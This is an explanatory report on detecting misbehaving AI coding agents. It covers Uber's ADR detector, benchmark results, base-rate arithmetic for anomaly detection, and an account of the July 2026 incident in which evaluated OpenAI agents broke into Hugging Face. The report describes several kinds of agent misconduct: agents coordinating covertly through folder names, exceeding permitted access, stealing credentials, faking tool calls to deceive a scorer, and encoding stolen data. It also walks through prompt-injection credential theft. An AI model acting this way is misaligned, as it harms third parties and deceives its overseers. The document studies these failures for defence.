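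Li and colleagues rejected a gateway as the main source because it would require changes to the coding tools, would not work with streamed replies and would miss the local context. Reading local files also has weaknesses, since a theft can be almost an hour old before the sensor collects any evidence. The files are the coding tools' own logs, so they can omit events. Dai and colleagues found such omissions in some of the agent harnesses they tested. A malicious script with the employee's access rights could also try to edit or delete the files before the next reading.

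The detector has two tiers because a thorough examination of every session would be expensive:

1. A language model with a short triage prompt screens everything. It looks for signs such as injected instructions, requests involving credentials and risky combinations of ordinary steps. It has instructions to pass on anything doubtful and to close only clearly harmless cases.
2. A second language model investigates what remains. It can read a tool's source code, look up known attack techniques and check company policies, and it chooses which of these it needs.

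In the tests, GPT-4o did the triage and Claude Sonnet 4 did the investigation. For the ticket theft, triage should detect the credential file. Claude Sonnet 4 could then inspect the tools' code and check whether policy allows an agent to send a key to an outside address.

A third component, the Explorer, searches for attacks before deployment. One agent varies known attacks, another tries them in an isolated environment, and a third writes advice for the second tier based on the most useful ones. Each attack receives a score:

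*F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*^1.2

Here *ε* is how far the attack progressed, *σ* is how harmless it appears and *τ* is the damage it could do. The best-scoring attacks survive and produce new variants. If a share *ρ* survives each round and each survivor produces *μ* variants, the number of candidates is multiplied by *ρμ* every round. Li and colleagues keep *ρμ* below 1, so the search always ends. With *ρμ* = 0.9, the number of candidates falls to about 12 per cent of the original after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰). The search may still end before it has found all the important attacks.

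### ADR-Bench and AgentDojo

Li and colleagues built the ADR-Bench benchmark from Uber's experience, public incident reports and earlier benchmarks. It has 42 malicious and 260 benign tasks, which use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls each. The attacks cover 17 techniques, from planted instructions to tools that impersonate other tools. GPT-4 generated some of the benign tasks.

The comparison included three other detectors. ALRPHFS matches behaviour against 301 stored attack patterns and gives unclear cases to a language model. GuardAgent uses a language model to check behaviour against 47 policies. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines fixed rules with a smaller model that classifies prompts. All four detectors also ran on 93 tasks from AgentDojo.

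| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks detected (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | ADR-Bench: cost and average time per task | AgentDojo: attacks detected (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024, 18.5 s | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001, 9.2 s | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012, 9.4 s | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459, 93.8 s | 37 | 21 |

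ADR detected 67 per cent of the attacks in ADR-Bench and raised no false alarms. Because the sample is small, the true recall on such attacks could be anywhere from roughly 50 to 80 per cent. The 260 results without a false alarm are also compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.1 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/260)). At 10,000 sessions a day, a rate of 1.1 per cent would mean over 100 false alarms daily.

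ADR's detection rate varied by type of attack. It found all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, and 13 of the 19 in which an attacker gained initial access or made the agent run something harmful. It found five of the nine that corrupted data or reasoning, but only one of the five that abused permissions. An agent abusing its permissions may use a tool it legitimately has for something beyond its task, so the individual actions can look normal.

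The other detectors did much better on AgentDojo than on ADR-Bench. LlamaFirewall, for instance, detected 37 of 38 attacks on AgentDojo but only 8 of 42 on ADR-Bench. AgentDojo contains only planted instructions, while detecting many of the attacks on ADR-Bench requires understanding what a tool does or what a company permits.

ADR also had an advantage on its own benchmark. Its second tier could consult a list of attack techniques based on the same framework as the benchmark, as well as policies written for it, while the other detectors used their own patterns and policies. Part of ADR's lead may therefore come from this information rather than its design. When the researchers removed the list of techniques, recall fell from 67 to 58.5 per cent. Removing access to source code reduced it to 57 per cent, but removing the policies made almost no difference.

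Triage saves money but misses some attacks. It closed 40.7 per cent of tasks itself, in an average of 2.3 seconds, against 29.7 seconds for tasks passed to the second tier. Sending every task to the second tier raised recall to 80.5 per cent, with two false alarms, but also raised the cost per task by 29 per cent and the average time to 28.1 seconds. That recall matches 33 of 41 attacks but no whole number out of 42, so one attack is probably missing from that run. The result still suggests that triage wrongly closed about five attacks, despite instructions to pass on anything doubtful.

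The cost is modest for a large company. If an average production session cost the same as a benchmark task, 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240. ALRPHFS was far cheaper, but it raised two false alarms for every attack it detected.

### ADR in production

The perfect precision on ADR-Bench does not carry over to production on Uber's computers. Analysts judged 34 per cent of the sessions in the review queue to be real problems and 49 per cent to be false positives. The remaining 17 per cent were real attack behaviour without malicious intent, mostly from Uber's own security testers. The false positives came largely from complex sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. Li and colleagues describe many of them as cautious escalations that analysts later resolved, but the analysts still had to review them.

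The most common real problem was exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that people or agents had inadvertently shared outside the company's network. There were soon too many alerts to review by hand, and the credential had often already left the network by the time an alert appeared.

Uber responded by adding a check that runs before a prompt leaves the employee's computer. Cursor and Claude Code let companies attach small programs, called hooks, to points in the agent's loop. Uber's hook searches each prompt for text that matches a known credential format or looks random enough to be a credential, and it can block the prompt. Of the 212 different strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2 per cent. The paper gives no recall for the hook. Because the hook checks prompts, it might not stop a theft like the one in ticket 4812, where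 the agent reads the key with one tool and posts it with another.

Uber also staged attacks to test the whole system. In one, based on the published AgentFlayer attack, a malicious email automatically created a ticket with hidden instructions. An employee's coding agent read the ticket, collected credentials from local files and sent them out over the web. ADR flagged the injected instructions, the access to credentials and the outgoing transfer. This is the closest available test of the ticket theft, but it was a single planned exercise, so it does not give a detection rate.

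Storing complete sessions creates a sensitive archive. Uber keeps the telemetry for 13 months, gives only security staff access and removes credentials automatically where it can. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could try to influence the detector and that a change of model or prompt could weaken it. They therefore fix the model and prompt versions and repeat both benchmarks before each update. Those tests would reveal a general decline but might miss an attack written to deceive the triage model. The paper leaves agent coordination protocols to future work, so its production results mostly describe individual coding agents on employees' laptops.

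## Unusual behaviour and unsafe behaviour

Some of the ADR alerts that Uber's analysts reviewed came from attacks that Uber had authorised its own security testers to carry out. Li and colleagues concluded that a detector has to take account of who the user is and what that person intends. Neither can be inferred from how unusual a session is, so a detector that looks only for unusual behaviour can flag safe actions and miss unsafe ones.

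### Four combinations

The following examples are invented, apart from their resemblance to ordinary office work:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The reader agent fetches a ticket and writes a summary | A reporting agent sends a contractor the full customer table every night, although the contractor needs only order totals |
| **Unusual** | A recovery agent copies every customer record to a spare server, in an exercise held once a year | The reader agent opens an SSH key and posts it to an outside address |

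An anomaly detector should classify the ticket summary and the key theft correctly. It will probably flag the recovery exercise, a false positive, and miss the nightly export, a false negative.

The export may have begun by mistake, when a developer selected every column of the table and nobody checked. If the operator builds the baseline afterwards, the export has happened every night, so its probability is 1 and its surprise is 0 bits. The recovery exercise happens on one night in 365, so its surprise is about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365). No surprise threshold can flag the export without also flagging the exercise.

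With access to the company's maintenance calendar, the detector could treat the copying on the night of the exercise as expected. More data about past exports would not expose the problem with tonight's export, because tonight's export matches all the earlier ones. Someone would find the problem by comparing the export with what the contractor needs.

Solomon and colleagues describe an attacker's main goal as making agents deviate from their intended behaviour. Their detector, LumiMAS, measures deviation from past behaviour. The two kinds of deviation match only as long as the agents have been doing what their operators intended, which the reporting agent has never done.

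### The same events under a different instruction

Suppose the user in the ticket example had instead asked, "Replace this SSH key and register the new one". An SSH key has a private half, which its owner keeps secret, and a public half, which the owner registers with each server. The reader agent would have to open the old private key as well, to sign the registration.

| Event | Theft | Replacement |
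|---|---|---|
| E1: request | "Summarise ticket 4812" | "Replace this SSH key and register the new one" |
| E4: `get_ticket` | The ticket's text, with the planted line | The name of the key and the address of the registration service |
| E6: `read_file` | The private key | The same private key |
| E7: `http_request` | The private key goes to an outsider | The new public half goes to the registration service |
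| E8: answer | A correct summary | A confirmation |

The replacement also needs a step that creates the new key. Apart from that step, both runs use the same tools in the same order. If the reader has opened a file only once in 1,000 ticket fetches, E6 scores about 10 bits in each run, and the detector correctly flags both as unusual. The temporal rule about keys and web requests would also flag both runs, unless the monitor counts the user's request as approval.

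Whether the replacement is safe depends on the instruction, the user's permission and the consequence. If the user works in sales and is not authorised to change that server's keys, the agent exceeds her authority by doing what she asked. If she is authorised but the agent posts the private key by mistake, the run is harmful even though the task was legitimate.

These facts are often in different places. The instruction is in E1, if the operator records content. The permission may be in an identity system or in a manager's approval of the change. The consequence may appear weeks later, in the login records of a server that somebody accessed with the stolen key. An event record can be complete, authentic and accurate and still contain none of these facts.

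Organisations also differ on which behaviour they consider unsafe. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) deliberately gave no general definition of "malicious" because it depends on each site's policy. Their example is peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military network might forbid and a university might regard as normal. Similarly, an agent sending source code to an outside model provider may be routine at a start-up but a serious breach at a defence contractor. The same detector could therefore have a low false positive rate at one company and a high one at the other, even if the agents behaved identically.

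### The argument for anomaly detection

The case for looking at unusual behaviour anyway has three premises:

1. Unsafe acts are rare.
2. Rare acts receive high anomaly scores.
3. Acts with high scores are worth examining.

If all three are true, analysts who examine the highest scores will find the unsafe acts, including kinds that nobody has described. Gates and Taylor pointed out that Denning listed two questions as open: whether a detector can separate anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies, and whether it would detect most intrusions. They complained that researchers had still not tried to answer these questions 19 years later.

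#### Are unsafe acts rare?

Sometimes unsafe acts are the most common kind. Gates and Taylor cite traffic records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where attacks were normal if scanning counts as an attack. On an arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses, a common way to look for weaknesses. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded.

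Some agent failings are also frequent. Li and colleagues report that credentials and other data were exposed relatively often at Uber. In customer-service tests by Xiao and colleagues, nearly every successful run broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A detector that learned from such runs would treat the violation as normal.

Defenders can reply that the attacks they worry about most are rare. Uber's experience supports this, since Li and colleagues describe the other categories of attack as exceedingly rare in production. With this reply, the premise holds for serious attacks, but frequent violations still require other methods, such as Uber's check for credentials in prompts.

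#### Do rare acts score high?

An anomaly detector can flag an act as unusual only if the act is rare in the features that its baseline measures. Suppose a deployment agent reads key files and makes web requests all day. If a planted instruction made it steal a key, the theft might be the only one in the company's history, but a detector that counts tool names would just add one file read and one web request to totals in the hundreds.

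Solomon and colleagues explicitly assume in their design that failures show up as abnormal execution or communication. Their tests support this unevenly, since LumiMAS did well on deceptive web pages but badly on poisoned reference data.

The usual response is to give the detector more detail, such as file paths, destinations and message text, which helps up to a point. If the baseline included the exact wording of every message, almost every session would be new, and harmless sessions would score as high as thefts. The operator has to decide which differences matter, and deciding sensibly requires already having an idea of what would be unsafe. Gates and Taylor recommend first choosing which malicious activities to detect, then asking which features of those activities might look anomalous.

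#### Are high scores worth examining?

Many of the anomalies found in networks were harmless. Gates and Taylor mention a 1990 study of a computer science department, where the causes were a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 method could detect eight kinds of anomaly in network traffic, only four of them potentially malicious. The others included equipment failures and sudden crowds of visitors to a popular site.

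The best defence of anomaly detection is that a score only directs an analyst's attention, and the analyst judges whether the event is harmful. On this view, flagging the recovery exercise is hardly an error, because the analyst checks the calendar and closes the case. Detecting harmless anomalies can also be useful. The malfunctioning machine needed repair, and so did the agent that AgentSight found repeating the same failed search.

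This is a good reply if checking is quick and there are few alerts. An analyst could ask the user in a minute whether she wanted a key replaced. Getting an answer takes much longer if the instruction came from another agent whose operator belongs to a different company. Gates and Taylor doubt that overworked administrators, already busy with known threats, have the time, or always the ability, to interpret unfamiliar anomalies. They also note that ranking events by how anomalous they are does not necessarily rank them by importance. The recovery exercise would be near the top of such a list and the nightly export at the bottom.

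The premise therefore needs to be stronger than it looks. Examining high anomaly scores has to be a better use of analysts' time than their other work, which depends on how many of the alerts are false.

### Sommer and Paxson on operational networks

By 2010, researchers had built many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations were using them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why machine learning had succeeded in other fields but seldom in this one, though they did not argue that it could never work. Most of their reasons also apply to AI agents, but two apply less strongly.

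They first argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble known examples than things unlike anything it has processed before. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, while an anomaly detector normally learns from legitimate activity alone and has to treat everything else as suspect. The argument also applies to detectors such as LumiMAS and TraceAegis. It applies less to ADR, whose language models can draw on general information about attacks and descriptions of known techniques, so it doesn't have to infer danger from novelty.

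Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A customer can ignore a poor book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. These problems are no less serious with agents, and automatic responses make false alarms worse by stopping legitimate work.

Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between reporting abnormal activity and telling the operator what it means. The gap is narrower for agents than it was for networks, because a trace can include the user's request, the retrieved text and the agent's stated reasons, and a language model can summarise them. But the stated reasons are self-reported, and LumiMAS's classifier often labelled deliberate manipulation as hallucination even when it was given the log. A gap also remains in interpreting permissions and consequences.

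Network traffic also varies enormously, even in basic properties such as the number and length of connections. This reason applies to only some agents. An agent that follows a fixed clinic procedure may be more regular than any network, while a research agent that chooses its own sources may be less regular. Sommer and Paxson suggested adding up traffic over longer periods to smooth out the variation, but doing this for agents would also hide a single unsafe session.

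Their last reasons were the shortage of training data and the difficulty of sound evaluation. Companies rarely share network traffic or prompts, because both contain private information. Researchers can instead run agents thousands of times in isolation, as in the LumiMAS tests, but simulated data can be too uniform. Researchers long relied on a simulated data set that Lincoln Laboratory at MIT produced in the late 1990s. Gates and Taylor report that several of its features, including the range of client addresses, varied far less than in real traffic. A detector trained on such data underestimates how much normal behaviour varies, and simulated users who all write clear, complete requests could have the same effect on a detector for agents.

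### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is unsafe, and the company uses a detector with a recall of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector will flag about 100 safe sessions a day, so about 99 in 100 of its alerts will be wrong.

The detector will almost certainly flag the unsafe session. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,999 harmless ones, which makes about 100 false alarms. In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are unsafe (the base rate), *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate:

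precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here that gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99), or just under 1 per cent. People tend to ignore *b* when they judge such cases intuitively, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces it with a medical example that has the same numbers. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99 per cent accurate, a patient who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of having the disease.

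The false positive rate matters far more than recall, as the same company's figures show for several detectors:

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision at 99% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 91% | 83% |

At the lowest false positive rate, most alerts are right even if the detector misses half of all unsafe sessions. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small office network with a million audit records and two intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion affects about ten records, so he grouped the records into 100,000 events. For two-thirds of the alerts to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of the alerts would be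 genuine.

Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. From this he judged that most operators will have lost faith in a system if half of its alarms are false. An analyst who has closed the last 99 alerts as harmless is unlikely to read the next one carefully, even though a hundred alerts a day may be manageable.

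Axelsson compared published detectors with his target false alarm rate. Every anomaly detector had a rate at least ten times too high, while the best of the other detectors came close to the target. His evidence on anomaly detectors came from only one study, and he added that nobody had proved such detectors could not reach the target.

Defenders have two replies to the arithmetic. The first is that one attack can affect many records. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder who uses a stolen account for days affects far more than ten records, which gives a detector more chances and makes the unsafe share of records larger. The same is true of an agent that has followed a planted instruction through many sessions, but not of the ticket theft, which takes two steps.

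The other reply is that even a precision of 1 per cent is a large gain over having no detector, and this is correct. An analyst who reads the 101 flagged sessions has a 99 per cent chance of finding the unsafe one, compared with about 1 per cent for 101 sessions chosen at random. But at ten minutes each, those 101 alerts take about 17 hours to read, or a full working day for two people.

The base rate also explains why results look so much better on a benchmark than in production. In ADR-Bench, 13.9 per cent of the tasks are malicious. A detector with 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would have a precision of 94 per cent on that mixture, but only 1 per cent at the company with one unsafe session in 10,000. Li and colleagues warn that the benchmark does not reflect how often incidents occur in production.

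Solomon and colleagues report an average false positive rate that would give that company about 2,700 false alarms a day, or roughly 1,100 after their classifier had cancelled some of them. LumiMAS may still help engineers find ordinary failures, which are much more common than attacks, but no security team could work through that many alerts.

### Reading a result of zero false positives

ADR produced no false positives on the benign tasks in ADR-Bench, but at 95 per cent confidence this rules out only false positive rates above about 1.15 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of benign cases gives a good approximation of the limit whenever a test produces no false positives.

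Several other systems described earlier also had no false alarms in their tests, and the same calculation applies to them:

| System | Harmless cases without a false alarm | Highest compatible rate | False alarms per 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRV | 28 requests | 10.1% | 1,010 |
| AgentSpy | 32 runs | 8.9% | 890 |
| Outside record of harness activity | 84 logs | 3.5% | 350 |
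| ADR | 260 tasks | 1.15% | 115 |

These are upper limits, so the true rates may be much lower. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, far more than any of these tests used.

The calculation also assumes, less plausibly, that the harmless cases are a random sample of real work. Ferrando wrote the AgenticRV requests by hand, and GPT-4 wrote some of the benign tasks in ADR-Bench. Real work may contain kinds of harmless sessions that no benchmark includes, like the analyses of large codebases that set off many of ADR's false alarms at Uber. ADR raised no false alarms on ADR-Bench, but on AgentDojo, a different set of tasks, it wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless ones (5.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 15 per cent). Its result on ADR-Bench therefore depends partly on which tasks that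 benchmark includes.

Uber's production figures do not establish the false positive rate either. Analysts found that 34 per cent of alerts were about real problems and 49 per cent were false. Leaving the testers' sessions aside, and assuming ADR finds two-thirds of all real problems, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent if one session in 10,000 has a real problem, and about 1 per cent if one in 100 does. Li and colleagues do not report the number of alerts, which would narrow this range. The 34 per cent is also an average over all kinds of incident. Exposed credentials are relatively common and other attacks are very rare, so an alert about one of the rare attacks may be much less likely to be right.

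### What a low alert count leaves out

A low alert count does not show how many cases a detector missed. Salesforce's detector would still raise fewer than 30 alerts a day if thefts doubled but the new ones all scored below the threshold.

Nearly all the unflagged sessions are safe, but that is not reassuring either. At the company with one unsafe session in 10,000, 99.9999 per cent of the sessions left unflagged by a detector with 99 per cent recall are safe. Without the detector, 99.99 per cent would still be safe. Harmless activity is so common that the absence of an alarm looks trustworthy whatever the detector's recall, which Axelsson describes as the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

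Choosing a low alert count can be reasonable. Li and colleagues run ADR in production with a setting that favours precision, to keep false alarms manageable. With this setting, ADR misses some attacks, and a review queue cannot show how many because missed attacks never enter it. An adversary can also adapt to a baseline, so recall measured on past attacks may not hold for future ones.

### Comparing the remedies

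#### Added context

Extra information can make the same event more or less alarming. A record that a manager approved a change to this key on this server would immediately distinguish the replacement from the theft. Some experimental evidence suggests that access to the source code of tools and to the list of attack techniques reduces both missed attacks and false alarms. ADR's recall fell when it lost access to either one, and the scores that Li and colleagues report imply that false alarms rose from none to about five without the source code and to about two without the list.

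Li and colleagues suggest that ADR hardly needed the company's policies because most attacks in the benchmark violated obvious security principles. The key replacement is harder to judge because whether it is safe depends on who may change which key, and the benchmark result provides little evidence about such cases.

Context can also change the base rate. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 daily sessions have access to any credentials, and a team runs its credential-theft detector only on those. If the one unsafe session is always among them, false alarms fall from 100 to 5 and precision rises from 1 to 17 per cent, even though the detector is unchanged. However, the team will miss any theft in a session that it wrongly believed had no access.

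#### Combined independent signals

Requiring two detectors to agree removes many false alarms if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose the original example had a second detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If the two detectors' errors were independent, only one harmless session a day would set off both, and precision would rise to 47 per cent. Combined recall would fall to 89 per cent, because a harmful session would also have to set off both.

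The difficulty is that the two detectors may not be independent, which is also a problem for Salesforce's three baselines. If both respond to novelty, both will flag the recovery exercise. If the second flags 20 per cent of the harmless sessions flagged by the first, there are 20 false alarms a day and precision is only about 4 per cent. A team gains more from a second signal that detects something other than unusual behaviour, such as a missing approval or an upload containing a key.

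A team can also wait for further signals before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem. Acting on every signal wastes effort because so many are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It therefore proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. Waiting is suited to catching an intruder who explores a network for days. In the ticket theft, only two seconds pass between the key read and the upload, so waiting would help the team investigate the theft but not prevent it.

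#### Severity weighting

Weighting alerts by severity changes the order in which analysts read them but not the number of false alarms. The natural measure is the probability that a session is unsafe multiplied by the harm it would do. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, the 101 alerts cost about $1,000 to review. That is worth spending if the unsafe session would leak a key to the customer database at a cost of $50,000, but not if it would break a message-format rule.

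Somebody has to estimate the harm, and the event may not contain the information they need. The path in E6, for example, identifies a key but not the servers it opens. If the software then multiplies severity by the anomaly score, the nightly export still scores zero, however sensitive the customer table is. The software has to count severity separately for the export to come to anyone's attention.

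#### Labelled review of unflagged sessions

The remaining remedy is to have people read a sample of the sessions the detector did not flag and label each one safe or unsafe. This is slow and will rarely stop an attack in progress, but it is the only one of the four remedies that measures what the detector misses in ordinary use. Staged attacks also measure recall, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

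A purely random sample has to be very large. Suppose reviewers read 100 unflagged sessions a day for 20 working days and find nothing unsafe. By the same calculation as before, the true share of unsafe sessions could still be about 0.15 per cent. The detector could then be missing 15 unsafe sessions a day out of 10,000, which is 15 times as many as the company believes exist.

Reviewers can do better by reading a larger share of the sessions where harm is possible. They might draw 10 per cent of the 500 sessions with access to sensitive data and 0.5 per cent of the other 9,500, or about 98 a day. In the estimate, each unsafe session they find in the sensitive group counts as ten, and each one in the rest counts as 200. The estimate for the second group remains rough, but just over half of the sessions they read are from the group where a missed unsafe session would do the most harm.

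This kind of review could also find the nightly export, which the detector never flags. If the export belongs to the sensitive group, reviewers have about a 96 per cent chance of drawing it at least once in 30 nights (1 − 0.9³⁰). The reviewer would still have to know, or ask, what the contractor needs.

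## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of detection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and private source code. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to write a working attack on software with a known weakness. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving weeks earlier and had investigated two alerts, so some of the detectors had worked, but this did not prevent the intrusion.

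### The signals at OpenAI

Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents ran in separate environments but shared a package store, an internal server from which they could install software. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI's staff and tools later picked up four signals:

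| Date | Record | Who noticed | Interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not reported | Not reported |
| 27 June | A port sweep (a scan for open network services) in the research network | A monitoring tool, then responders | An ExploitGym run was using the store as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
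| 5 July | An outage of the store after heavy agent activity | Monitoring systems, then responders | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the store | Responders took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls by accounts tied to the store | A monitoring tool, then responders | Linked to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face | Responders began stopping the runs |

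By the end of June, the responders had traced the sweep to an evaluation and found that its agents were exchanging messages through the store, but the run continued.

The July alert came only because the agents had overloaded the store. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, fixed the weaknesses they had identified and reported one to the store's maker. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

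The agents obtained the first confirmed data from Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 on 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until 13 July. OpenAI's report lists no further alert until 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first obtained data. Even that alert concerned activity in OpenAI's own network, which the company says played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and this response, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and created another administrator account.

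Hugging Face had meanwhile disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store. The two companies made the connection by comparing their records, because neither had enough information alone.

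### About 1,200 agents on one message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' side of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined the attack.

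Someone checking one agent at a time would have missed most of this coordination. The agents wrote their messages as folder names in the store, so each message looked like an ordinary request to a package server. One agent might find a credential and another might use it hours later. Only an event graph that covers shared storage would link the two events.

The volume was a more obvious sign. Agents wrote more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, an average of over 500 an hour, in a place where they had no reason to write to each other. A simple count of new folders might have flagged this, but only against a baseline from before the message board existed, because legitimate package use made up only a small part of what the investigators later found there.

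The investigators started with about 20 million entries from the store. They kept the 1.2 million that began with a prefix the agents used for messages, and reassembled these into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning, and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest had disappeared when the agents' environments reset.

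The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

The transcripts were also partly inaccurate. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 per cent, an agent had faked a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the task.

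OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from those transcripts, though neither report explains this. The altered results are a practical reason to keep a second record outside the agent's environment, as Dai and colleagues did for coding agents.

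The investigators had six days to analyse 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore only estimates, though good ones.

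### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's first account of its own detection was favourable. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model sorts the company's security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise, and that correlating those signals flagged the compromise.

The fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July was more critical. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them in time and the alerts received too low a severity. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, so they were inside Hugging Face's systems for nearly two and a half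 days.

Those days included a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that paging could previously take longer.

The number of events made correlation difficult. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, 44 per cent of them from 11 July alone. Most led nowhere, according to extracts from its timeline that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new approaches. A rule that waited for a few strong signals from one account or machine could easily have missed the successful path among the failures.

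The reconstruction also depended on some of the agents' logs, which few victims can expect to obtain from an attacker. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved these logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform logs.

Even with the logs, much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had encoded their data. A plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. Language models helped with the decoding and, by Hugging Face's estimate, cut days of work to hours. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and so blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

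### Four places where detection can fail

A system can fail to record an act, or record it without any person or tool detecting it. People can also notice an act but misinterpret it, or understand it but fail to escalate it to anyone who will stop it. These four failures call for different remedies.

Missing records explain the least here. OpenAI had kept enough for investigators to reconstruct most of the agents' activity weeks later. Some activity was lost, for example in resets, and before 6 July many agents shared a login for the package store, so the login alone could not identify which agent had written a note. Neither gap would have prevented OpenAI from discovering that agents were exchanging messages.

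There is strong evidence that detection failed from 8 to 19 July. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, were not active in these evaluations. OpenAI had mainly used chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, on its internal coding agents. The agents in ExploitGym often wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and acting outside their task, so there was plenty for such a monitor to flag.

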